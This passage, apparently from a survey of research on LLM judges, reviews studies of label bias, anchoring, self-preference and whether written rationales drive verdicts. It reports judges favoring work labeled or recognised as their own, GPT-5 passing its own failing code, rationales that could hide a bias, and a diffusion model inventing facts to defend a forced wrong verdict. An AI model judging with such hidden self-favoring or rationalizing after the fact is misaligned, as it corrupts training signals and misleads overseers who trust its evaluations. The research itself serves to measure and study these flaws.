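Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. To keep writing style out of the experiment, they had each model choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. Acting as judges, the models rated these selections on four seven-point scales. The researchers paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that it had scored similarly. They then presented each selection to the judge both as "your own selection" and as the work of another language model.

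Judges scored the same selection 0.43 points higher on average when told it was their own. The real author made no detectable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with its unlabeled ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labeled as its own and scored work labeled as another model's about the same, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labeled as another model's. Each judge also wrote a justification of two or three sentences, but the main analysis uses only the scores.

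When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered those for feasibility, so the effect wasn't simply general leniency. It more closely resembles a stereotype about the author, which could also change what a judge writes about a proposal.

Labels can also have large effects when a system writes no reasoning. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested three recent systems that return choices, scores and probabilities without explanation. One system, Clef Flash, chose between two summaries, one labelled as written by a human and the other as written by an AI. Swapping the labels changed its choice in 39.53% of pairs. Another, Perplexity Decider, chose the funnier of two texts, with a note saying that 80% of earlier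 readers preferred one of them. Moving the note to the other text changed its choice in 40.40% of pairs, while repeating an identical request changed it in only 0.08%.

These percentages count every changed choice, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel out. The repeated requests show how much choices vary when the labels stay the same. The results mean that a large shift alone isn't evidence that a label acted through a written rationale. They don't establish how labels affect a judge that does write reasons, because labels could also influence its choices through those reasons.

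### Anchoring to an earlier score

Some systems have a model revise an answer several times and score each version, and the judge may see the score from the previous round. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether the previous score influences the next one. They used 20 fixed answers of moderate to good quality, on tasks ranging from summarizing to reviewing code. Eight judges scored the answers out of 5, both without history and with a note that called the answer a revision and gave its attempt number and previous score. The previous score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the answer.

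Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when the note was present. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, while Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. The note contained more than the number, so the attempt count or the wording may have caused part of the drop. Although the paper is recent, these judges date from 2024 and 2025.

Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried instructing GPT-4.1 to analyze a single summary step by step against each criterion before scoring it, and warning it to ignore the note. Neither remedy reduced the drop. But a self-judging model learns from rankings, which stay the same if every candidate loses half a point. For training, it matters more whether an answer with a higher previous score gets a higher new one. The third column of this table shows how much the new score rises for each extra point in the previous score, and the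 last column uses that slope to estimate the gap between the new scores of two identical answers with previous scores of 3.9 and 1.0.

| Prompt | Average drop | Increase per extra point | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 0.63 | 0.51 | 1.5 |
| Warning to ignore the note | 0.46 | about 0 | about 0 |

By this measure the warning worked, at least on this summary, because it removed the part of the bias that could reorder candidates. Step-by-step analysis nearly doubled that part. Writing an analysis could let the judge find faults that fit the previous score, rather than focus it on the answer.

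That explanation is speculative. The researchers don't report whether the rationales mentioned the earlier score or became more critical. They also added the step-by-step instruction to a prompt that listed the score before the rationale, so some of the extra analysis may have come after the score. The original self-rewarding loop isn't exposed to this bias, because each of the three evaluations of an answer starts afresh.

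### A judge's preference for its own writing

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers more than their quality justifies. It is the most obvious worry about a model that judges itself, but it is hard to measure because a strong model's answers often are better.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used problems with checkable answers to separate justified self-preference from bias. They looked at cases where exactly one of two answers was correct. On mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 96.57% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

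The second figure looks like strong evidence of bias, but a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a good solution from a bad one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for this. They took questions where the judge's own answer $o_J$ was worse than some reference answer $o_R$, and found another model whose answer $o_K$ was also worse than the reference. They then compared the judge's probability $s$ of choosing each inferior answer over the same reference:

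$$\text{excess} = s(o_J, o_R) - s(o_K, o_R)$$

If the judge is merely confused by the question, it should be about equally likely to choose either inferior answer, and the excess should be near zero. On a set of general requests, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own inferior answer with a probability of 37.6%, but the excess was only 4.9 points. On news summaries, the excess for GPT-4 was about −18 points, so it was more likely to choose another model's poor summary than its own.

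Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, evaluator uncertainty (the judge's general difficulty with questions it answered badly) explained an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. When this was accounted for, about half of the earlier positive results were no longer statistically significant. The share explained varied considerably, however. Llama-3.3-70B still had an excess of 23.3 points on general-knowledge questions, and Qwen2.5-72B had 20.0 points on mathematics. Larger models tended to have more unexplained self-preference.

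If writing out reasoning reliably reduced self-preference, that would suggest the reasoning affects the verdict. Chen and colleagues found that judges favored their own wrong answers less often when they wrote a long chain of thought first. Roytburg and colleagues, using the new control, found no consistent reduction, and Qwen models seemed to favor themselves more after reasoning. The two results don't support a general conclusion.

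Other 2026 studies found self-preference under conditions that might have been expected to remove it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges decide whether answers met individual criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passes a particular test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as to pass failing code from unrelated models, though such errors were rare, and 97% of its decisions overall were correct. When the researchers sorted the code into four groups by how hard it was to judge, the ratio was zero in the easiest group and between 7 and 15 in the other three.

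On a companion set of instruction-following tasks, such as writing without commas, the bias was smaller, and only two of twelve judges showed a statistically clear preference for their own answers. Judges on these tasks had to give a verdict with no other text, so at least those two could favor their own answers without writing a rationale.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 620 questions from practicing doctors. Eight models answered every question and then ranked all eight answers with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the average rank the other seven gave it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap was 2.94 positions. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference. Showing the models' names slightly reduced the average gap, from 1.24 to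 1.15 positions on a subset of 200 questions.

Since hiding the names didn't remove the preference, Ansari and colleagues suggest that the judges respond to style, formatting or habits of reasoning. The preference could also arise because a model draws on the same information, right or wrong, when it answers and when it judges. For example, a model that describes a drug as safe in pregnancy may mark that answer as accurate, whoever's name is on it. The model could be right and the other seven judges wrong. The physicians' review of the answers was still incomplete, so the study doesn't show which judges were more accurate.

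In the experiment with story elements by Chae and colleagues, by contrast, judges showed no overall preference for their own unlabeled selections once the analysis accounted for the selections' quality and the judges' strictness. But the judges rated combinations of prewritten sentences, so none of the wording was their own. The different results would make sense if self-preference depends mostly on wording, formatting or factual beliefs, which the selection task largely removes.

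### When every candidate has the same author

In the original self-rewarding loop, all four candidates come from the model that judges them. A fixed bonus for its own work therefore can't affect the ranking. Suppose the judge's score for candidate $i$ is

$$S_i = q_i + b + f_i$$

where $q_i$ is the score that the answer's quality deserves, $b$ is a bonus for being the judge's own work, and $f_i$ is a bonus for phrasing that is familiar to the judge. The difference between two candidates is

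$$S_i - S_j = (q_i - q_j) + (f_i - f_j)$$

and $b$ has disappeared. If the judge added 0.5 to each of the four basil answers, A would still come first, D would still come last, and the training pair would be the same. The exception is at the top of the scale. A judge that can't go above 5 might give 5 to several good answers that it would otherwise have told apart. The fixed bonus also starts to matter if a developer adds answers from people or other models to the pool.

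The familiarity term doesn't cancel. If answer C used phrases that the model tends to produce, the bonus could raise it above answer A, as padding did in the earlier example. Training would then make C's phrasing more probable relative to the rejected answer's. If the judge scored more probable phrasing higher, the next version would favor such phrasing more strongly, and the bias could grow with each round.

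The evidence for such a taste is mixed. According to Chae and colleagues, Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that judges favor text with low perplexity, meaning text to which the model assigns a high probability. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related more closely to answer length and to a judge's ability to recognize its own output than to perplexity. In the medical study, self-preference was weaker for a model's longer-than-usual answers to the doctors' questions but stronger for its longer-than-usual conversations with simulated patients, so it isn't a fixed bonus in practice. However, each model gave only one answer to each question, so the comparison doesn't show whether self-preference would reorder several answers to the same question.

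None of the self-preference studies discussed here checked what the judges wrote about self-preference in their rationales. The acknowledgment test would be difficult to apply because, without a label, the judge has nothing definite to mention. A judge that favored familiar phrasing would probably call the answer clear or natural, and a reader couldn't tell whether that description was accurate or a sign of bias. An experimenter could instead have a different model reword some of the candidates while keeping their content, and measure how the scores change. A rationale swap would then show how much of that change is due to words like "clear" in the rationale.

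## Experiments that remove, move or isolate the written reasons

In the label experiments, the judge gave its verdict before its reason, so the reason could not have affected the verdict. Some other researchers have told judges to leave out the reason or write it at a different point. Others have tried to make the judge decide only from evidence it had already written down.

### Judging without a rationale

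Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built SAGE, a test of LLM judges that needs no human ratings. It has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the researchers count the pairs where the two verdicts differ. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six come from Gemini-2.5-Flash, so they are close in quality, as the candidates in a self-rewarding loop usually are.

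In the main experiment, the judges wrote a detailed explanation before each verdict. The researchers repeated the experiment with a prompt that asked only for the verdict. Ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent on the easy version, as did seven on the hard version, where the other six became more consistent. The table gives the share of hard pairs with conflicting verdicts for eight of the judges.

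| Judge | With an explanation | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 26.9% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2% | 41.7% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that on hard pairs weaker judges need the explanation, while some of the best don't. Their results only partly fit this conclusion. Without the explanation, Qwen3-4B, one of the smallest judges, hardly changed, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the least consistent, improved. Gemini-2.5-Pro is a reasoning model, so it may still have reasoned without showing it when the prompt asked only for a verdict. Hidden reasoning can't explain the results for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, which aren't reasoning models.

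DeepSeek-V3's explanations may have influenced its verdicts even though it improved without them. The judge writes a new explanation each time it sees a pair. If it stresses accuracy the first time and tone the second, and its verdicts follow the explanations, the verdicts may conflict. Removing the explanations removes this source of variation, so the improvement could mean that the explanations were driving the verdicts, but erratically. Greater consistency also doesn't imply greater accuracy, since a judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent.

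Gemini-2.5-Flash comes closest to a self-judging model here because it compared its own answers on the hard version. Its consistency barely changed without the explanation. This is weak evidence that the explanation didn't matter, because Gemini-2.5-Flash can also reason before it replies, and many individual verdicts could have changed while the average stayed the same. The original self-rewarding loop scores answers one at a time, which often gives a different ranking from direct comparison. On the hard pairs, GPT-5-Chat gave a higher score to the answer it preferred in a direct comparison only 41.5% of the time, and no other judge did better. Equal scores probably account for part of the disagreement.

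In another variation, a judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair of answers to that question. Conflicting verdicts fell by 16.1%. Text that a judge writes can therefore make its verdicts more consistent, although a rubric states general criteria rather than the reason for a particular choice.

### Accuracy with and without reasoning

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, measured accuracy instead of consistency. They had three small Qwen3 models, whose "thinking" mode can be switched on or off, judge pairs of answers from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, thinking raised accuracy from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat questions and from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning questions, but only from 95.1% to 96.1% on easy chat questions. The smallest model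 stayed below 50% on difficult chat questions in both modes, so reasoning doesn't make up for a judge's lack of basic ability.

The benefit of thinking does not seem to come from extra computation alone. Jayarao and colleagues also combined several verdicts made without thinking, which took three times the computation of a single verdict. This was more than the 4-billion-parameter judge used when thinking in any category, but it improved accuracy by less than two points in each. Lanham and colleagues' results with rows of dots also support this conclusion. The content of the reasoning seems to matter, or at least the chance to build on earlier steps.

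Thinking also made that judge more consistent when the prompt contained irrelevant information. When a note said that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, the judge's consistency was 91.8% with thinking and 86.6% without. However, thinking slightly lowered consistency on difficult chat questions when the prompt named an answer's supposed author, so it doesn't reliably protect a judge against labels.

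Reasoning can also make verdicts less accurate. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), 13 small judges marked solutions as correct or incorrect, either within ten tokens or after reasoning for up to 8,192. Eight of the judges were more accurate with the short verdict on mathematics, while reasoning first helped eight on general reasoning tasks. The largest effects were on general tasks, such as questions about what a pronoun refers to, where reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

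Laddha and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer, which may explain why their mathematics results differ from the large gain on reasoning questions in the Qwen3 study. A judge with an answer key can often check a solution by comparing two numbers, and a long analysis gives it more chances to make a mistake. A self-judging model usually has no answer key and may have to solve the problem itself, so the Qwen3 result is probably the better guide, although the judges in that study were comparing other models' answers.

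### Ranking answers by the probability of "Yes"

A self-judging model can also produce training pairs without writing any reasons. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, showed a model one answer at a time and asked whether it was suitable. They took the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the next token and calculated

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

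On the RewardBench pairs, the "Yes" probability was much more accurate than the five-point scoring from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* for all eight small models tested. With Qwen2.5-7B, it ranked the better answer higher in 77.7% of cases, compared with 49.8% for five-point scoring. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 78.1% and 17.4%.

Mistral's 17.4% is far below the roughly 50% that a judge would get by picking answers at random, so it may not mean that written reasons make judging worse. Garg and colleagues explain that five-point scoring often gave both answers the same score, and a tie counts as a failure to identify the better one. If Mistral's untied scores were as accurate as its "Yes" probabilities, ties in about 78% of pairs would explain the entire gap. For Qwen2.5-7B, ties in 36% of pairs would explain it. The researchers also chose the wording of the Yes/No prompts automatically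 to get good performance, which may have widened the gap.

A fairer test would keep the five-point scale but replace each single score with the average of the numbers 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. This would break most ties. The experimenter could then compare the scores with and without a rationale in the prompt.

When Garg and colleagues trained models on their own "Yes" rankings, the results were comparable to those from training on a strong reward model's rankings. So a model can produce rankings that improve it without writing reasons.

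### What a change in accuracy leaves open

If removing rationales lowers a judge's accuracy, then writing them must have changed some verdicts. But accuracy is an average, and it gives only a rough idea of how many. Suppose that every verdict is a choice between two answers, and that a judge is right in a share $a$ of cases with reasoning and a share $b$ without. If $a + b$ is at least 1, then

$$|a - b| \;\le\; \text{share of verdicts that differ} \;\le\; (1 - a) + (1 - b)$$

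The lower limit applies if every change goes in the same direction. The upper limit applies if the judge gets no question wrong both with and without thinking. For the largest Qwen3 judge, thinking changed between 19% and 61% of verdicts on difficult chat. On easy chat, it changed between 1% and 9%, so more than nine in ten verdicts would have been the same without it. On difficult chat, the effect could be far larger than the 19-point improvement suggests.

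Counting every verdict that changes when the rationale is removed would not show that the stated reasons caused the changes, because removing the rationale also removes everything else in it. Suppose a judge compares two answers about growing basil and starts by writing, "The user wants to keep the plant indoors." It then prefers the answer that discusses light, and says it chose that answer because it is clearer. Restating the request may have led the judge to give more weight to light and changed its choice, while the remark about clarity had no effect. In that case, removing the whole rationale would change the verdict, but removing only the remark about clarity would not.

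Removing the written reasons also changes the judge's instructions, and that change alone can alter the verdict. To show that a particular reason drives the verdict, an experimenter has to change that reason and nothing else in the prompt.

### Reasons before or after the verdict

Moving the rationale from before the verdict to after it avoids some of these problems, because the judge writes a rationale in both conditions. The rationale can affect the verdict only when it comes first.

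van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models assigned the blame to the writer, the other party, everyone or no one, or declined to give a verdict. In the usual prompt, the verdict came first and the explanation second. The researchers reversed the order and counted how many verdicts changed. As a comparison, they left the order alone and moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task.

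| Model | Changed with explanation first | Changed with instructions moved | Differed between identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.0% | 39.0% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.0% | 11.0% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.0% | 19.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.0% | 21.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% | 8.3% |

Putting the explanation first changed more than a fifth of the verdicts. But moving the same instructions to a different place (middle column) changed almost as many verdicts overall, and for GPT-4.1 it changed nearly twice as many, even though this gave the explanation no new opportunity to affect the verdict. The order effect is therefore not good evidence that the explanation influences the verdict, since it could be mostly a general sensitivity to the layout of the prompt.

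The direction of the changes is slightly more informative. With the explanation first, models more often blamed everyone or no one (20.5% of verdicts, compared with 15.2%), perhaps because a model that has just described both sides is less likely to pick one. But a consistent direction doesn't prove that the explanation was responsible, because moving the instructions also shifted verdicts consistently, toward blaming exactly one party.

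The percentages for identical runs also aren't a perfect baseline. They give the share of posts on which three runs didn't all agree, which overstates how often two runs would differ. But they come from all 2,939 posts, while the other columns come from 100 posts chosen to include equal numbers of GPT-4.1's four main verdicts. That sample has a larger share of posts for which the model blamed everyone or no one, and those verdicts were the least stable. Using it makes the layout effects look larger than they would be for ordinary posts.

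On a simpler task, accuracy changed little when models gave their justification before their verdict instead of after it. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, had models decide whether evidence supported or refuted 500 real claims. Llama 3.1 8B was right 69.7% of the time with the verdict first and 72.5% with the justification first, a difference of about 14 claims. Qwen3-8B scored 89.5% with the verdict first and 88.0% with the justification first. Qwen3-8B used its thinking mode to reason before its visible response in both cases, so the order of the visible parts may have had little effect on what it had already worked out.

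### Recording the evidence before scoring

Judges could also write down the relevant evidence first and then use it to choose. Tapwal and colleagues tried this with five judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all older open models such as Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The judges compared two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries, with the same content in different words. But the researchers labeled one as written by a language model and the other as written by a traditional program that copies sentences from the document.

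The study used three prompts. The first asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The second also named four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third, called an evidence lock, told the judge to write notes on each criterion, with quotations but no verdict, and then to score the summaries using only those notes.

In one test, the researchers gave a judge the wrong labels, collected its verdict, and then revealed the correct labels. With the first prompt, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Naming the criteria made almost no difference, but with the evidence lock the judges changed only 5% to 22%.

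The results for the separate conditions don't fit the explanation these percentages suggest, which is that the labels controlled the verdicts until the evidence lock was added. With the first prompt, Mistral-7B chose the same one of the two summaries in all 1,000 pairs, whether the labels were correct or wrong. If only the labels had mattered, correcting them should have changed nothing, but Mistral changed 76% of its verdicts. The correction itself may have prompted the change, for example because the judge treated it as a sign that its first verdict was wrong. In that case, the evidence lock mostly made judges less likely to change their verdicts.

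Other results are better evidence that the lock reduced the influence of labels. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92, so a good judge should call most pairs ties. Without labels, the judges did so for 71% to 84% of pairs with the criteria prompt and 82% to 94% with the evidence lock. Correct labels reduced the rate to between 8% and 22% with the criteria prompt but left it almost unchanged with the lock. The lock also reduced the effect of padding one summary with redundant text, which raised that summary's share of the verdicts by 9 to 14 points with the criteria prompt and by no more than 2 points with the lock. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

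The natural explanation is that the notes contained no important difference between the summaries and the judge based its verdict on them, which would mean the written evidence drove the verdict. But the evidence-lock prompt, as printed in the paper, still contains the document, both summaries and their labels, and nothing prevents the judge from using them despite the instruction to use only the notes. The instruction may instead have worked as a warning to ignore the labels, much as a warning in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment stopped an earlier score from affecting the new one.

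The paper describes the criteria prompt as asking for notes before the verdict, but the printed version lists the verdict before the explanation and doesn't ask for notes. If the judges followed the printed version, the evidence lock was the only prompt that had them write anything substantial before choosing. Its advantage over the criteria prompt could then come from writing before choosing rather than from the lock itself.

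### The written record as the only input

Singh's version of the evidence lock makes clear what the judge can see when it decides. The judge first reads the request and both answers and records evidence about each, without saying which is better. A separate call to the same model then receives only this record, not the request or the answers, and chooses an answer or declares a tie. For comparison, a structured prompt asked for criteria and evidence and then a verdict in one response, with the answers still in view.

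The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both with hidden reasoning switched on. They evaluated 1,500 pairs of answers from three datasets with human preferences. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders with each of four prompting methods, for a total of 24,000 judgments.

| Method | Claude's agreement with people | GPT-5's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison with an explanation | 75.3% | 75.8% |
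| Evidence and verdict in one response | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Verdict from the record alone | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Verdict from separate records of each answer | 67.3% | 69.2% |

Asking for more detailed evidence made no clear difference while the judge could still see the answers. When the judge saw only the record, agreement fell by 4.3 points for Claude (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.7) and 5.6 points for GPT-5 (4.2 to 7.0). Agreement also fell compared with the ordinary method for both judges in all three collections.

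The result suggests that judges normally use more than they write down. If the record contained everything that mattered to the verdict, removing the answers should have done no harm. A separate model's comparison of the judges' explanations with people's reasons gives some support for this. With the structured prompt, Claude's explanations included the criterion that people considered decisive in 72.1% of cases, compared with 65.2% when it had only the record. No human checked the comparison model's labels, so they are weaker evidence than the agreement figures.

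On the other hand, judges given only the record kept most of their advantage over random choice, which would agree with people half the time. Claude's agreement with people was 26 points above that level with the structured prompt and about 22 points above it with the record alone. For GPT-5, the figures were 26 and about 20. But because the record quotes the answers, the second call may be judging the quotations afresh rather than following the first call's reasoning about them.

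Reversing the order of the answers changed about 9% of Claude's verdicts and 8% of GPT-5's under the structured prompt. When the judges decided from the record alone, it changed 19% and 16%. The judges wrote a new record for each order, so differences between the records could have changed the verdict. Their written evidence presumably also varied somewhat under the structured prompt, but fewer verdicts changed. The simplest explanation is that seeing the answers let the judge correct a one-sided or incomplete record.

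Singh points out that the evidence lock changed several things at once. It removed the answers, added a second call, and prevented the judge from revising the record. The second call also lacked the original request and any hidden reasoning from the first call that wasn't in the record. Giving the second call both the record and the answers would help separate these effects. If agreement recovered, the missing information would be the likely cause. Singh recommends this arrangement for practical use but did not test it.

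Ties also complicate the result. The judges could declare a tie, but the human preferences included no ties, so every tie counted as a disagreement. If working from a record led the judges to declare more ties, agreement would fall even if they never switched to the worse answer. If the extra ties replaced verdicts that agreed with the human preferences about 76% of the time, extra ties in only 6% to 7% of cases could explain the whole drop.

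Agreement was lowest when the judge recorded evidence about each answer separately (last row of the table). A description of a single answer may leave out the detail that distinguishes it from a rival. In the original self-judging loop, the model also evaluates each answer without seeing the others, but this avoids part of the problem because the model can still see the answer when it gives the score.

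### Why the two evidence locks gave different results

The evidence lock improved judging in one experiment and harmed it in the other, but the experiments measured different things. Tapwal and colleagues mostly used pairs of equivalent summaries and measured how well judges resisted labels. Singh used pairs for which people had a preference and measured how often judges agreed with it. A judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect result in the first experiment, because its verdict would never change after a label correction, and the worst possible result in the second, because it would never agree with a human preference. Anything that makes judges more cautious therefore improves results in the first experiment and worsens them in the second.

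The locks also differed. The small judges apparently received notes in addition to the summaries, while Claude and GPT-5 received a record in place of the answers. Both results would make sense if written evidence influences the verdict but is incomplete. Notes would steady a judge that is easily distracted by labels, but a judge relying on them entirely would miss details that matter when one answer really is better.

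The second experiment is in some ways closer to self-judging, because training needs a winner and a loser. The original loop discards ties, so a method that produced more of them would leave fewer training pairs. The first experiment is also close in some ways, because answers from the same model often have nearly the same quality. Neither experiment had judges evaluate their own answers.

### A definition that counts influence as a fault

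Tapwal and colleagues present their results as evidence about faithfulness, so their formal definition matters. Write $X$ for the relevant features of the document and summaries, $r$ for the rationale and $s$ for the verdict. They call a rationale faithful if

$$P(s \mid X, r) = P(s \mid X)$$

The condition is that, once we know the relevant features, the rationale gives no further information about the verdict. It is meant to fail when a rationale contains information about something irrelevant, such as a label, but it also fails when a rationale legitimately influences the verdict.

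A judge might write about drainage in half of its runs and then usually choose basil answer A, and write about brevity in the other half and then usually choose C. Its rationale helps predict its choice, so the definition counts the rationale as unfaithful, even if the judge has correctly stated what determined its choice.

The condition is also too easy to meet. Tapwal and colleagues turned off random sampling, so a judge given the same prompt should always produce the same rationale and verdict. If we know the input, the rationale adds no information. Without labels, any rationale would therefore meet the condition, including one the judge invented after choosing.

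Labels create a different problem, because a rationale can fail the definition by admitting a bias and pass by hiding it. Suppose a judge always prefers whichever summary has the "language model" label. If the judge openly writes this, its rationale reveals which summary had the label and therefore predicts the verdict, so it fails. If the judge writes only that both summaries cover the main points, the rationale reveals nothing about the verdict and passes.

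The experiments don't depend on this equation. Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test it directly, and they measure whether verdicts and explanations stay the same when the labels change. That is a reasonable test of a judge's resistance to labels, but it doesn't show whether the judge's reasons drive its verdicts, because both could be stable without being connected.

### Forcing wrong verdicts and corrupting justifications

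In the same fact-checking study, Devasier tested the connection between justifications and verdicts using a masked diffusion model. This unusual kind of language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order, so each word can depend on words before and after it. An experimenter can therefore fix either the verdict or the justification and let the model fill in the other.

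The model was LLaDA-8B, and its answers had room for a justification of about 48 tokens. Devasier first inserted the wrong verdict for each claim. In 44% of cases, the model wrote a justification that supported the right verdict instead. In the other 56%, it defended the wrong verdict. Most of these justifications contained faulty logic, and some contained invented facts. For example, the evidence confirmed that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the US Supreme Court but gave no date. With the verdict fixed as "false", the model wrote that the claim had the date wrong and supplied an incorrect date of its own. A second language model sorted the justifications into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

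Devasier then reversed the test. He gave LLaDA the corrupted justifications, blanked out words such as "true" and "refuted" that would give the verdict away, and had it fill in only the verdict. LLaDA was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 86% to 89% when it wrote its own justifications and 97.1% when it was given justifications written by people. The claim and the evidence were the same throughout, so the model could have ignored a bad justification and checked the evidence again, but often it didn't.

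This is the kind of change that the definition of "drive" requires, and it had a large effect. The corrupted text did more than remove useful information. Judging by the published accuracy figures, about 71% of the claims were false, so a model that always answered "false" would have scored higher than 57.3%.

Part of the drop may come from the blanked-out words, though. The model was right on only 17.2% of the true claims, compared with 73.4% of the false ones. Devasier suggests that after the blanking, a justification for rejecting a claim still contains revealing words such as "hoax", while one for accepting a claim loses most of its clear signals. The model may then fall back on an assumption that claims under investigation are usually false.

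The tests show that influence can run in both directions between the verdict and the justification, but they don't show which direction is normal. Without interference, LLaDA usually settled on a verdict within the first few steps, even if the prompt asked for the justification first, and then filled in the justification around that verdict. Devasier also prevented it from choosing a verdict until it had written part of the justification. Accuracy was 86.6% when it had to write a quarter first, 79.2% with half and 71.9% with 90%. In many cases the model favored the right verdict early on but switched to a wrong one as the justification grew. The model wrote the misleading text itself, so the effect can't be a peculiar reaction to text from somewhere else.

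A judge that writes from left to right and gives its rationale first can't fit that rationale to a finished verdict, as LLaDA can. It can still fit the rationale to an early leaning, and some of the models that Cox and colleagues tested had such leanings before they started to reason. The corrupted-justification test would also work on a left-to-right judge. For a self-judging model, researchers would change one criticism in one of the model's own rationales and check whether the score moves far enough to change the training pair.

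## What a judge's internal activations show

Devasier changed the wording of justifications and measured the effect on the verdicts. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine the computation that turns the wording into a verdict and alter it partway through.

### Reading activations and replacing them

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every token has a list of numbers, called its activations, which each layer updates using the lists of earlier tokens. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token. It runs through all the layers again for every token it writes.

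A researcher who reports finding a verdict "early" could therefore mean early in the text or in an early layer of the model. Only the position in the text is relevant to whether the verdict came before the rationale.

A linear probe, the kind of classifier behind many of the results on early leanings, multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and adds up the results. For activations $h$, weights $w$ and a constant $b$, it estimates the probability of some property as

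$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the training formula. A probe this simple can't do much reasoning of its own, so if it succeeds, the information was probably already in the activations. But the judge may not use that information. A probe could easily tell from a judge's activations that the basil request is in English, which has nothing to do with why answer A beats answer D.

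Activation patching tests influence by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose a judge is given basil answers A and D in that order and picks "first", but picks "second" when the order is swapped. The experimenter repeats the original run, but at one layer replaces the activations at the last token before the verdict with those from the swapped run. If the judge now picks "second", the copied activations were enough to determine the verdict. Patching the last layer always has this result, because nothing else feeds into the output, but patching an earlier layer may not, because the layers after it can still draw on the two answers in their original order.

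### A readable preference may not be one the judge used

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims that are easy to confuse:

- A researcher can read a preference from the judge's activations.
- Changing the activations changes the verdict.
- The judge itself used the preference that the researcher read.

They provide evidence for reading and for changing, and they state that they have not established use.

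The study covered 64 openly available models, with 0.36 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 14 datasets. The largest accuracy gap between judges' verdicts and probes trained on their activations appeared on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark where the answer that looks better is worse. There, the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels 45.6% of the time on average, worse than guessing, while probes trained on the same judges' activations matched the labels 84.6% of the time.

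Much of that gap may come from length, since always choosing the shorter answer would be right 79.9% of the time on this benchmark. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the statistical influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. So the activations contained some information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect. The gap was much smaller on JudgeBench, a set of mostly technical questions, where a probe beat the verdicts by about two points.

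The probe was trained on human labels, so it can't show what information the judge used. It finds whatever combination of activations best predicts those labels, even if nothing later in the network responds to that combination. Patching can't identify what the judge used either, because it replaces everything at one position and layer, including information about length and order. The two measures also seem unrelated. Across 39 judges, the depth at which patching changed a verdict had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much better the probe matched human labels than the verdicts did.

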